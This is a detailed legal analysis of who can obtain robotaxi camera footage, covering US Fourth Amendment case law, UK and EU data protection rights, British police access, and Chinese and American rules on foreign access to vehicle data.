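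Alito predicted "seismic waves" from the decision, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes it as a modest extension of *Carpenter*. The extension is modest for phones, because the Court mainly removed a time limit. Its effect on cameras depends on which part of Kagan's opinion lower courts emphasize. Her argument about searchable databases could apply to video of a whole city. But she also distinguished *Knotts* partly because the police in that case had followed a car only on public roads, which are most of what a robotaxi films.

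### The Baltimore planes

The closest appeals court decision on images of people in public is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Under a 2020 pilot program, a contractor flew planes over Baltimore during the day and photographed about 32 square miles every second. People appeared only as blurred dots, and the contractor normally kept the images for 45 days. After a serious crime, analysts could follow the dots to and from the scene. Community activists sued to stop the program.

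The Fourth Circuit ruled 8–7 for the plaintiffs, holding that police conduct a search when they access the aerial images. The city argued that the planes could not identify anyone and lost track of everyone at night. The majority answered that people have habits and usually start and end the day at home, so police could combine the tracks with other information to identify them. Blurring faces alone would therefore not defeat a similar claim against a robotaxi fleet.

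Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem for that claim. An analyst in Baltimore could follow one dot across the city without interruption, whereas a robotaxi fleet would give a detective only scattered images, and he would have to guess which of them showed the same person. The Baltimore majority also distinguished its case from older rulings on ordinary security cameras, which it left in place.

### Pole cameras and plate readers

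Police sometimes mount a camera on a utility pole to watch one building. Federal appeals courts have mostly allowed this without a warrant, even for long periods. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the Seventh Circuit held that about 18 months of video of the outside of a man's home was not a search. The Tenth Circuit reached the same result in 2024 for a camera that watched a house for 68 days. The First Circuit split 3–3 in 2022 on eight months of video. A pole camera records much more about its one address than a fleet records about each of the many it passes, but it loses people when they leave the frame.

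Plate-reader networks are more like a fleet because they record the same car in many places. In January 2026, a federal judge in Virginia upheld Norfolk's cameras, finding that they did not capture enough to reveal the whole of a driver's movements. He added that such a system could become unconstitutional "someday", according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026). The drivers who sued have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case. Civil liberties groups support them, and the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) emphasizes that the networks pool location data on people who are not suspected of anything.

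*Chatrie* gave opponents of plate readers a new argument. In The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target*, Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice, which represents the Norfolk drivers, says the justices considered everything in Google's database, not just what police took from it. Flock replies that its cameras photograph cars at single moments in public view, while a phone transmits its owner's position everywhere. Both readings of the opinion are fair, and judges have disagreed over them.

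In Oklahoma, Judge Sara Hill on October 1 excluded from evidence methamphetamine found in driver Melisa Kyle's car. A Tulsa County deputy had seen the car change lanes without signaling and noticed its California plate. He searched Flock without a warrant, got a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states, questioned Kyle about her travels and found the drugs. Hill pointed out that phones also move in public places where people can see their owners (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*).

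Other judges have disagreed. In September, another federal district court ruled for the police, in a decision covered by Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and said a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold" for Flock's capabilities, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Lewis considered each record only a snapshot of a car on a public road. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) sees recent federal and state cases moving toward Hill's position. That may prove right, but none of these district court rulings binds other judges, and Flock says most courts still agree with the company.

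The number of sightings doesn't explain the split. According to the campaign site Ban Flock Cameras, Norfolk's 176 cameras recorded the two drivers 475 and 325 times in four months, or about 120 and 80 times a month. They lost even though, by this count, they had passed cameras more often than Kyle. The judges disagree about whether a series of snapshots amounts to tracking, and a fleet operator's archive would raise the same question.

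### Who could object to four police requests

Suppose a detective asks a robotaxi operator for four things:

| Request | Whose privacy is at stake | Who besides the operator could object |
|---|---|---|
| One rider's trip history | The rider's | The rider |
| Cabin footage of one of those rides | The rider's and any companions' | The rider, and perhaps a companion |
| One exterior clip for a known time and place | That of the few bystanders it shows | A defendant who appears in it |
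| All exterior footage from a neighborhood over a week | That of everyone who lives there or passes through | A defendant whose movements it shows, or residents who sue |

The operator could challenge any of these demands. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a police demand for their guest registers before handing them over. But a company will mostly argue about its own burden and the scope of the demand, and it has no duty to defend a bystander's privacy.

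A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence only if police violated his own rights, under *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978). Alito made this point about the church inside Chatrie's geofence, saying that Chatrie had claimed no privacy there and could not object on behalf of other people. Bystanders who are never charged have no trial in which to object. They could sue, as the Baltimore activists did, but they would have to know about the request and show that it affected them.

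Riders have a strong claim to Fourth Amendment protection for their trip history. A list of pickups and drop-offs can reveal visits to a clinic, a church or a lover's home. Riders order the car by phone, and Kagan named ride-sharing apps among those that track their users. The government's best answer is that riders want the operator to know where they are going. Kagan wrote that people did not truly share their Location History, since they did not want Google to look at it, but a taxi rider has to give a destination. On that view, the trip record resembles the deposit slips in *Miller*.

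ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the Court didn't settle when people truly share information with a company. The rider should still win more often than not, especially if the records include the phone's own GPS positions. ZwillGen reads *Chatrie* as requiring a warrant for those positions, no matter how short the period they cover.

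**Cabin footage.** Many riders would mind police watching cabin footage more than reading a list of addresses, but their legal claim to the footage is weaker. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court listed a taxicab among the places where the Fourth Amendment protects people. *Katz* helps riders if police bug the car, but here the operator recorded its own vehicle with cameras it had disclosed, and the video is neither a record of a phone's location nor a diary kept by the rider. A court would probably side with the government on silent video. Sound would be a closer question, particularly if a microphone had recorded a private conversation without the rider's knowledge.

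When police obtain a single short clip from an exterior camera, the government has by far the better argument. Anyone on the sidewalk could have seen what the camera recorded, the clip doesn't show anyone's movements from place to place, and police have long collected similar video from shops. A defendant could cite Kagan's statement that the amount of data does not matter, but she applied that principle to a database that could already show nearly everywhere a person went. The principle doesn't help the defendant if the archive that holds the clip can't do that.

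**A week of exterior footage.** The outcome here is uncertain. The defendant would combine the Baltimore decision with *Chatrie* and argue that police were collecting a record of a whole neighborhood so that they could choose later whom to follow. The government would answer that the record has many gaps. In the earlier bus-stop illustration, a fleet that passed six times an hour recorded the person on only about one day in five, though a person who also walked around the neighborhood would be recorded more often. Most judges would probably accept the government's argument about a fleet of that density. A judge who agreed with Hill might not, and the argument will weaken if fleets grow and software links the clips.

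Gorsuch's approach would do little for bystanders in either request for exterior footage, because they have no account with the operator and no terms that call the footage theirs. A robotaxi operator also usually films for its own purposes rather than on the government's behalf, so the constitutional question normally arises only when police get the video. By contrast, AEI's *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* argues that Flock counts as part of the government because it works under police contracts and puts cameras on public property. If so, the Fourth Amendment could apply from the moment Flock takes a picture.

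### Testing the week of footage as a reverse request

The detective's request for a week of footage is a reverse request because it names no suspect. If obtaining the footage is a search, the detective needs a warrant that meets two requirements restated in *Chatrie*, probable cause and particularity. Probable cause means a fair probability that the operator has the footage and that it will help catch or convict someone. Particularity requires the warrant to describe the search specifically enough to keep it within its justification.

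Police can easily argue probable cause for a large request, as the warrant in the Yusufi case showed. The more video they ask for, the more likely some of it is useful. But a high chance that an archive contains one relevant minute doesn't justify taking the rest of the footage.

The request should fail for lack of particularity. If someone was shot at nine on Friday evening, the detective can justify requesting video from the surrounding streets shortly before and after, but not video from Tuesday, unless there is evidence that the killer visited the area then. A string of burglaries might justify requesting video from several short periods in one week, each tied to a particular break-in, but not from the days between them.

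The detective's request is far broader than the warrant in *Chatrie*, whose first step covered about 0.07 square kilometers for one hour. If the neighborhood covers one square kilometer, a week-long search would cover about 14 times the area for 168 times as long, or roughly 2,400 times as much space and time combined. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found even the smaller search unconstitutional.

Some judges would reject even a narrow reverse warrant. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind the Fourth Amendment forbids. This August, a federal judge in Mississippi ruled the same way on cell-tower dumps, in which police get records of every phone that connected to a tower. Google had to search all its Location History accounts to find the phones inside a geofence. A fleet operator can instead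 look up which cars passed a corner and retrieve only their video, so a request for ten minutes of video from one corner is easier to defend.

Video is worse for privacy than Google's data in one respect, though. Google first gave police positions without names, while ordinary video immediately shows faces and license plates. A judge could order the operator to send a blurred copy first and require police to get further permission to see a particular person's face. That would meet Jackson's objection that officers had chosen for themselves whom to investigate further.

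These tests protect a defendant only if police searched something in which he had a privacy interest. If a court decides that he had none in street footage, he cannot challenge the warrant under the Fourth Amendment, even if it was far too broad. Limits on police access to the footage would then have to come from statutes or from the operator.

### What the statutes add

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act that covers stored data. It applies to companies that let users send communications, or that store or process data for the public.

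It is unclear whether the act binds a robotaxi operator, which sells rides rather than communications. In 2005 a federal court held that taking reservations online did not make the airline JetBlue a communications provider. The act might still cover an operator's messages between riders and support staff, and perhaps account records connected with that messaging service.

Exterior footage almost certainly falls outside the act, because it is neither a message or file that a customer stored with the operator nor a record about a customer. The case for covering cabin footage is slightly stronger because it concerns a customer, but the operator still recorded it for its own use. So the act wouldn't stop an operator from releasing street video without a warrant. *Chatrie* wouldn't either, because, as ZwillGen points out, it binds only the government.

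Where the act does apply, *Chatrie* may override its weaker standards. ZwillGen warns that court orders issued without probable cause may no longer be enough to obtain some sensitive data.

California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, passed in 2015, goes further. It generally requires a warrant before police can compel a communications provider to hand over information about its users' communications, including their locations. It also protects "electronic device information", which covers anything stored on a device or generated by operating it, and so includes data from a robotaxi's cameras and computers.

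But the rule on device information restricts police only when they demand the information from someone other than the device's owner or a person the owner has allowed to possess it. Waymo owns its cars, so a demand to Waymo for their street video probably falls outside the rule. Police would need a warrant to compel Tesla to provide a clip generated by a customer's car, because the customer owns the car. In California, a pedestrian may therefore have more statutory protection when recorded by a private Tesla that sends the video to the company than when recorded by a robotaxi.

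This gap matters particularly for reverse requests. When police have no identified target and use a warrant under the California act, they must report it to the state's Department of Justice, which publishes the report. If an operator's own footage falls outside the act, police can demand a neighborhood's video without creating that public record.

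## Robotaxis in London and European data protection law

Anyone filmed by a Waymo on a London street can ask the company to share or delete the footage. These rights come from the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both laws protect people who have never dealt with the company that holds their data. The United States has no federal equivalent. California's privacy act comes closest, but Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights* lists a separate form for exterior footage only for UK residents.

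### One request for a clip

Suppose a woman sees a Waymo pass her bus stop in Hackney at 8:40 on a Tuesday morning. She uses Waymo's form to request access to the recording rather than its erasure, and gives the street and time as precisely as she can. Waymo may check her identity and can take up to 30 days to respond, or longer if it notifies her. If it finds the recording, it sends her a blurred clip of about 30 seconds.

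The clip shows her that the car filmed the stop, that Waymo still had the video and how much of the street was in view. The law also entitles her to know what Waymo uses the video for, how it decides how long to keep it and what kinds of recipients have received it. She already knows she was standing at a bus stop, so those answers could be more useful to her than the clip.

People have a right to a copy of their own data, so a company would normally blur everyone except the person asking, but Waymo blurs her too. If it stores only blurred video, it is sending her what it has, but if it also keeps the original, she gets less than it holds. Waymo doesn't explain on the form which it does. It does have a decent reason to blur her, because it can't easily tell which person at the stop made the request. An abusive ex-husband who knew her routine could claim to have been there, and a clear clip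 would show him whether she was there and with whom.

A bigger problem is that, in practice, she can ask only about the car she noticed. Other Waymos may have recorded her on other mornings, but she would have to know when they passed to get those clips. She could ask for everything Waymo has on her, but Waymo could answer that it has no way to find her. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to identify someone, and since 2025 British law has stated that a company need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes a similar view in its 2020 guidelines on video. In one of its examples, someone who visited a busy shopping mall has to narrow the time to an hour or two. To answer her full request, Waymo would need an index of Londoners' faces, which would be much worse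 for her than an incomplete answer.

If she asks for erasure instead, Waymo must delete video it no longer needs. If it still wants the video for testing, she can object, and it must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Waymo could meet the request by permanently blurring her and keeping the rest of the scene. But deleting or blurring a clip does not undo what driving software may already have learned from it.

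She also can't tell how soon she has to make her request. According to Lambeth Council's *Subject access requests*, the council generally keeps CCTV footage for a calendar month. Vauxhall One, which runs a business district in the same borough, keeps its footage for 14 days. Waymo doesn't say how long it keeps footage, so a request made after three weeks might be too late.

The clip would also be of little use if a driver had hit her and fled, because Waymo normally blurs license plates. Vauxhall One warns that access requests are unlikely to help after traffic collisions and points to an exemption for legal claims, under which her lawyer or insurer could ask for the footage. But the exemption only permits a company to hand over the video, so she would need a court order if it refused.

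### Test cars on London's streets

Waymo does not yet carry paying passengers in London. Its London page lists 20 local authority areas for its trials, which typically run around the clock with trained specialists in the cars. Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began taking paying passengers on September 3, 2026, with 12 vehicles (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). Each vehicle has a licensed driver at the wheel because Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

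Companies have been able to apply for a driverless permit since May 15. By mid-October, none of the three groups planning a London service had formally applied, according to Wright's *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (2026). The third group is Lyft's Freenow with China's Baidu. The national government issues the permits but needs TfL's consent. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urged TfL to demand clear plans for data sharing, among other things, before it consents. TfL can give or refuse its consent only once. Its strategy director told the committee that TfL can't attach conditions to a permit and has no further role once the cars are on the street.

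The wait for a permit changes little for bystanders, because the test cars already film them and data protection law already applies. In 2019, Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg and noticed unusual attachments, which were cameras for training a driver-assistance system. The data protection regulator in Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state, fined the company €1.1 million in 2022. The car had no signs about the filming, and Volkswagen had not assessed the privacy risks or signed the required data protection contract with the firm that did the driving. The regulator did not object to the filming itself.

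### What operators owe the people they film

A company needs a legal reason, known as a lawful basis, to use personal data. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2023), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, pointed out that an operator can't get consent from everyone on a street. Operators therefore usually rely on "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine interest, using the data must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

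In its privacy policy, Waymo lists mapping roads and testing and improving its cars as its interests. It says it has weighed these against the interests of the people it films and will provide information about this on request. Unless a regulator or court steps in, Waymo itself decides whether its interests justify the filming. Using cameras to avoid hitting people is easy to justify, but storing the same video for months in case it improves later software is harder, although the shortage of examples of rare events is a good reason to keep some of it.

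An operator also can't justify constant filming just because the video might be useful after a crash. The European Data Protection Board wrote in its video guidelines that a dashcam installed for that purpose should not continuously record traffic and people near the road. Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, though it still let a driver use such a recording as evidence. A robotaxi operator has a better argument for filming, since its cars need the cameras to drive, but that doesn't justify keeping the video afterwards.

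The GDPR also requires companies to minimize data, collecting and keeping no more than they need for their purpose. Chapman recommends that vehicles blur faces and license plates as they record, where possible, and that operators show why they need any unblurred footage.

**Storage.** The UK GDPR sets no fixed number of days for keeping recordings. Chapman writes that it requires a declared reason for keeping anything beyond 31 days, but that figure is not in the regulation. A month is a common choice for CCTV. Guidance on video surveillance from Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says the period should depend on the purpose of the recording, not on the system's storage capacity. The European Data Protection Board is stricter, at least for ordinary security cameras. It expects stronger reasons the longer video is kept beyond 72 hours, since a shopkeeper will usually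 notice a broken window by then. A company that trains driving software can argue for much longer, and Chapman suggests seven years for the safety data that a vehicle regulator would need. Because the same principle can lead to three days or seven years, it restrains an operator only if the operator states a purpose for each kind of recording. Waymo's promise to keep data no longer than "reasonably necessary" mostly restates the law.

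Operators must also tell people about the filming. Chapman calls for signs on the vehicles and a public contact for questions. Waymo's cars carry links to its privacy policy. Few pedestrians could read a link as a car drives past, but the company's name is enough to look up the policy. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wear body cameras must give passengers the essential information when filming them, but can provide the details elsewhere. The reasoning seems to apply to cars that film pedestrians, although the ruling does not bind British courts.

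A fleet operator almost certainly has to carry out an impact assessment before it starts filming, since the GDPR requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. The operator must describe the filming, assess the risks to people and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before filming starts. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so bystanders may never see it, but TfL (2023) did publish one for the camera cars that read license plates to enforce London's emissions charge.

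Operators have to work out many of their obligations from guidance on other cameras. The Information Commissioner's Office covers dashcams in its general guidance on video surveillance. The European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on connected cars recommend processing data inside the vehicle where possible, but they expressly exclude cameras that film public places because national laws on such filming differ. Regulators can still apply the general law to a particular product, as the Dutch regulator did with Tesla's Sentry Mode.

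### Uber's unblurred road video

Other firms own and drive the cars that collect street video for Uber and its self-driving partners. In Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, which covers Britain and the EU as well as other places, the company is more open than Waymo about faces:

| | Waymo | Uber's road video |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Legitimate interests in mapping, testing and improving its cars | Its own and its partners' legitimate interests in developing self-driving technology |
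| Faces | Blurred in clips for bystanders | Not blurred in training data |
| Retention period | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| European recordings | May go to the United States | Stored in Europe, but Uber may allow access from elsewhere |

Uber says it does not blur faces because eye contact or a quick turn of the head can show whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. This is plausible, because human drivers look for the same signs. But Uber has to show that the software needs real faces, and it cites no measurement of how much worse the software would do without them. A developer could test this by replacing each face with an artificial one looking in the same direction and comparing the software's performance. Chapman accepts that tracking people's gaze may improve safety, but wants operators to remove identifying details once they have analyzed it. A need to see faces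 also wouldn't explain why the training data would need legible license plates.

Uber contractually forbids its partners from identifying or profiling anyone in the video. This protection is useful, but bystanders can't check whether the partners comply. Uber also claims that data from its lidar, radar and other sensors "cannot be used to identify individuals". That claim is too strong for lidar, given the gait experiments by Shen and colleagues.

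People who want Uber to delete their image face the same difficulty as the woman in Hackney. They have to supply the place and time, and Uber may ask for a description to help find them. Because the faces are not blurred, Uber at least has a chance of picking out the right person.

### How British police can get the footage

Police in Britain can often get video from a company by asking for it, without going to a judge. The GDPR normally stops a company from using data for an unrelated purpose and requires it to be open with the people concerned. The Data Protection Act 2018 lifts these duties where they would be likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime or the prosecution of offenders. A detective typically writes to the company, describes the footage and explains why the investigation needs it. The company can refuse, because the exemption only permits disclosure.

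The company still needs a lawful basis for handing over the video, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made one easier to establish. The Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes detecting and investigating crime. A company that relies on this list doesn't have to weigh its interests against those of the people in the video. Waymo says in its privacy policy that it relies on the list in the UK for purposes related to crime. This is hard to reconcile with its London page, where Waymo tells residents that it uses sensor data "solely to develop and validate" its driving technology.

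Disclosure must still be necessary, which limits how much a company can lawfully give. It could probably hand over ten minutes of video from the street where someone was stabbed, but probably not a week of video from the whole neighborhood. An American judge would consider similar questions before signing a warrant, but here the company answers them itself.

If someone stole a phone at the woman's bus stop, a detective could in principle get the video that afternoon, unblurred if Waymo still had the original. The woman might wait 30 days for her blurred copy. If she asked whether police had received the video, Waymo could decline to tell her for as long as the answer might harm the investigation. She has far more rights against Waymo than a bystander in San Francisco does, but police may find it easier to get video of her than of that bystander.

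Waymo could choose to be stricter than the law, but the European part of its privacy policy does not include its co-chief executive's 2025 promise to resist requests without valid legal process. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's product chief told Koopman that the company had spent months working with London's police and emergency services, but the quoted remarks are about running a fleet, not handing over footage.

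When a company refuses to hand over data, police in England and Wales can turn to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A magistrate can issue a search warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a sufficiently serious offense and that the material is likely to be of substantial value to the investigation. Police normally need a production order from a more senior judge to obtain business records held in confidence. The company gets advance notice of the application and must not delete the material in the meantime. A rider's trip history might count as confidential, but street video probably doesn't, because the operator hasn't promised confidentiality to the people filmed.

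A British warrant also doesn't authorize a search of servers in California. An agreement between Britain and the United States lets British judges directly order some American companies to produce data. It covers companies that let the public communicate or store data, so a taxi company's own street video may fall outside it. Police might therefore depend on Waymo's cooperation more than the statute suggests.

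The law is less settled for live viewing. Police who asked an operator to secretly follow a particular person with its cameras would probably need authorization under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Chapman thought it was unclear how this act and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 apply to automated vehicles, and asked the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to issue guidance.

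Britain also has no third-party doctrine, and its human rights law can protect people in public. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, because the rules left officers too much choice about where to use it and whom to look for. Bystanders could make a similar argument if police collected large amounts of fleet video and searched it for faces, but their case against the use of a single clip would be much weaker.

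Police powers in the EU vary by country. German data protection law also lets a company volunteer data for the prosecution of crimes, but only if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the reasons for sharing it, a balancing test that Britain has dropped. German prosecutors can also compel a company to hand over evidence.

### Data rules in vehicle law

Britain and Germany have also written data rules into their laws on automated vehicles, mainly to find out whether the cars are safe. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require an operator to collect and share particular information as a condition of a driverless permit. The act restricts what recipients may do with this information, but ministers can authorize further uses by regulation. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. The permit rules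 are already in force, and the government plans to bring the full act into force in the second half of 2027. Neither the permit rules nor the inspectors' powers set a deletion date for street video, so how long it can be kept still depends on the UK GDPR.

German law is more specific. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has required the keeper of an autonomous vehicle, usually the fleet operator, to store 13 kinds of data, including the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, weather conditions, the software's status and any commands sent from outside. Camera images are not on the list. The keeper must record the data on certain occasions, such as accidents, near misses and unplanned evasive maneuvers, and give them to the federal vehicle authority on request.

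The same act requires cars that a human and a computer take turns driving to log when control switches between them and where the car is at the time. Police can demand the log to find out whether the human or the computer was driving. The log must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. German lawmakers set these limits for data about drivers, so the operator still has to decide how long to keep video of pedestrians.

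## Foreign access to vehicle data: the Chinese and American rules

China and the United States see street video as a risk to national security as well as to privacy, because a foreign company's cars could film a military base or report where a general's driver goes each morning. European data protection law deals mainly with the privacy risk. Both China and the United States have written rules to keep such data from foreign governments.

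### What may leave a car in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published its provisions on automotive data in August 2021, and they took effect that October. They bind carmakers, parts and software suppliers, repair shops and ride-hailing companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Car Privacy and Security Regulation is Effective on October 1, 2021* (2021).

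The article of the Chinese rules that matters most to bystanders deals with consent. A company can ask a driver for consent, but it can't ask everyone who crosses the road in front of the car. If the company has to film those people for safe driving and sends the recordings out of the car, it must anonymize them, for example by deleting images that could identify someone or reducing faces to outlines. Curran and colleagues left open whether a car that simplified its images would drive worse. The Chinese rule avoids this problem because it applies only to data that leaves the car, so the car may still use the sharp images to drive. However, developers lose the faces that Uber says its partners need for training.

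The state only "advocates" some of the other principles, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021). They recommend that cars process data on board unless they have to send it out, collect nothing unless the driver changes the setting for that trip, and use cameras with no more range and resolution than their function needs.

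The provisions are strictest about "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the public interest or people's rights. This includes the movement of people and vehicles around military zones and government offices, exterior video that shows faces or license plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. A company must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad. Officials can then check at random that the company sends only what the assessment allowed.

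A robotaxi fleet that kept legible faces would quickly pass the 100,000-person threshold for important data. Properly anonymized video no longer counts as personal information, so having the car blur its footage should spare a company some of these duties and protect pedestrians. A company that holds important data must report to the authorities every December what it has, where it stores it and for how long. Chinese operators must disclose a retention period for street video to their regulator, though not to the people filmed, while Waymo does not disclose one to the American public.

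### Mapping limits and bans on Teslas

China has long reserved surveying for licensed companies. In August 2022 its Ministry of Natural Resources applied this to smart cars, ruling that a company is surveying when its cars collect coordinates, images or lidar point clouds of the roads around them. A foreign-owned company must leave that work to a licensed Chinese company. Including lidar makes sense for a government worried about maps, since a point cloud gives the dimensions of a building or bridge more directly than a photograph does.

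Some Chinese authorities kept Teslas out of certain areas altogether. In March 2021, news agencies reported that the military had barred them from its compounds because of their cameras, which can film the surroundings even when the car is parked. Musk replied that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. The next year, police in Beidaihe, the seaside town where Communist Party leaders meet in summer, told Reuters that Teslas would be barred for at least two months. Guards can enforce such bans without knowing anything about the car's software.

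In April 2024 the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers announced that 76 car models from six companies, including Tesla's Shanghai-built cars, met four data requirements, one of which was anonymizing the faces of people outside the car. Tesla said local authorities then lifted their restrictions on its cars. This is good evidence that manufacturers can build face anonymization into mass-produced cars when access to a large market depends on it. It doesn't show how many faces the software misses, and Franchi and colleagues found that a picture can reveal a person's job even with the whole body blurred.

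### What the Chinese state can get from Apollo Go

Storing data in China keeps it from foreign governments, but the Chinese government can still obtain it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to investigate crimes or protect national security. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but the provision does not mention a court. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty to assist intelligence work. Both laws apply to Chinese companies, including Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis.

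The Chinese government also receives some vehicle data without requesting it each time. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that more than 200 manufacturers of electric and hybrid cars, including Tesla, were sending their cars' locations and dozens of other readings to government-backed monitoring centers. Apollo Go's cars are electric, so the authorities can probably see where they are.

Chinese law would let police demand Apollo Go's street recordings, but the Associated Press's report doesn't document a case in which they did, so police access to the video is an inference. Chinese police may also need robotaxi video less than American police do, because they have so many fixed cameras of their own.

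Unlike the storage rule, the anonymization rule also gives bystanders some protection from the Chinese police, if Baidu follows it. Baidu cannot hand over images of faces that never reached its servers, although officers could still seize a car and look for the original footage on board.

### The American rule on connected vehicles

The US Commerce Department published its own rule in January 2025. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) argues that China and Russia can compel companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with their intelligence services. If such a company supplies a car's software or modem, its government could extract the data the car collects or take control of the car remotely. This argument doesn't require evidence that a carmaker has already done either. The bureau also cites malware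 that China has placed in American infrastructure networks, which is evidence of intent but involves equipment other than cars.

The bureau first considered six vehicle systems, then narrowed the list to two after companies complained that it was too broad. The two are the connectivity system, which links the car to the outside by mobile network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and the software for automated driving. The rule covers both hardware and software for connectivity but only software for automated driving, so it does not ban a Chinese camera or lidar as such. It mainly concerns who controls the car's connection and driving software, and has little to do with what the car films.

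Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, want to go further. Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026) compares the rule with the bill they introduced in April 2026:

| | Rule of 2025 | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Software | Banned from model year 2027 | Banned from January 2027 |
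| Connectivity hardware | Banned from model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year | Banned from January 2030, with a wider definition |
| Whole vehicles | No sales by makers under Chinese or Russian control, from model year 2027 | No vehicles made or designed in these countries, or by makers more than 15% owned there, from January 2027 |

The present ban on whole vehicles applies even to cars built in the United States, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes. Polestar, an electric-car brand linked to China's Geely, builds one model in South Carolina. Popa (2026) reported in June, in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*, that the Commerce Department had refused Polestar permission to keep selling new cars. Volvo, which belongs to Geely, faced the same restriction but got approval, according to King (2026), in *U.S. Bans Polestar From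 Selling Cars*. Makers under Chinese control also may not run robotaxi services in the United States, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*.

Since June 2026 the department can also approve individual suppliers and products that the rule would otherwise ban, if the supplier shows that it has dealt with the security risks. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) describes this as a new registry. The change makes the rule more flexible, but the level of protection will depend on how thoroughly the department checks suppliers' claims.

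### Waymo's Ojai before the Senate

Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, is a test case for the scope of these rules. Zeekr, another Geely brand, makes the base van in China. Waymo's service in Denver and San Diego has used only Ojais since September 1, and an analyst firm expected Waymo to import 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026).

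In *Written Testimony*, prepared for a Senate hearing on February 4, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), urged Congress to help American companies win a global race against Chinese ones and backed the connected-vehicle rule. At the hearing, Moreno questioned how Peña's warnings about China fitted with buying the van from Geely, Carscoops reported, and accused Waymo of getting around the new federal rule, according to SFist (2026). Peña answered that the vans arrive without any software and that Waymo installs its own, according to *Senators grill Waymo and Tesla over robotaxi safety, liability, and China*. Electrek adds that Zeekr also leaves out the connectivity hardware and sensors, and that Waymo finishes the vehicles in Mesa, Arizona, with the supplier Magna.

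Waymo's legal argument is sound if this description is accurate. The rule bars a Chinese-controlled maker from selling vehicles that contain connectivity hardware or the covered software, so this prohibition does not apply to a van that has neither. Zeekr has to leave out even the modem from model year 2027 on, although the general ban on importing Chinese connectivity hardware starts only with model year 2030.

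The surveillance argument for the Senate bill is weaker in Waymo's case. Senator Bernie Moreno's office warns in its summary, *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), that data can flow to Beijing if Chinese companies control the technology inside American cars. Waymo says Geely doesn't control the technology in its van, but the bill would ban the van anyway because Zeekr makes it in China. Moreno's office also objects to subsidized Chinese prices, and the bill as introduced covers airbags and seatbelts, so the bill is partly meant to protect American industry.

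Still, one argument for judging a vehicle by its origin is that an inspector can easily find out where a factory is, but would struggle to prove that nobody had hidden a transmitter in a battery controller. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended version of the bill in July, though several senators expected further changes. Waymo told Axios that it supported the bill's broader aims and intended to comply.

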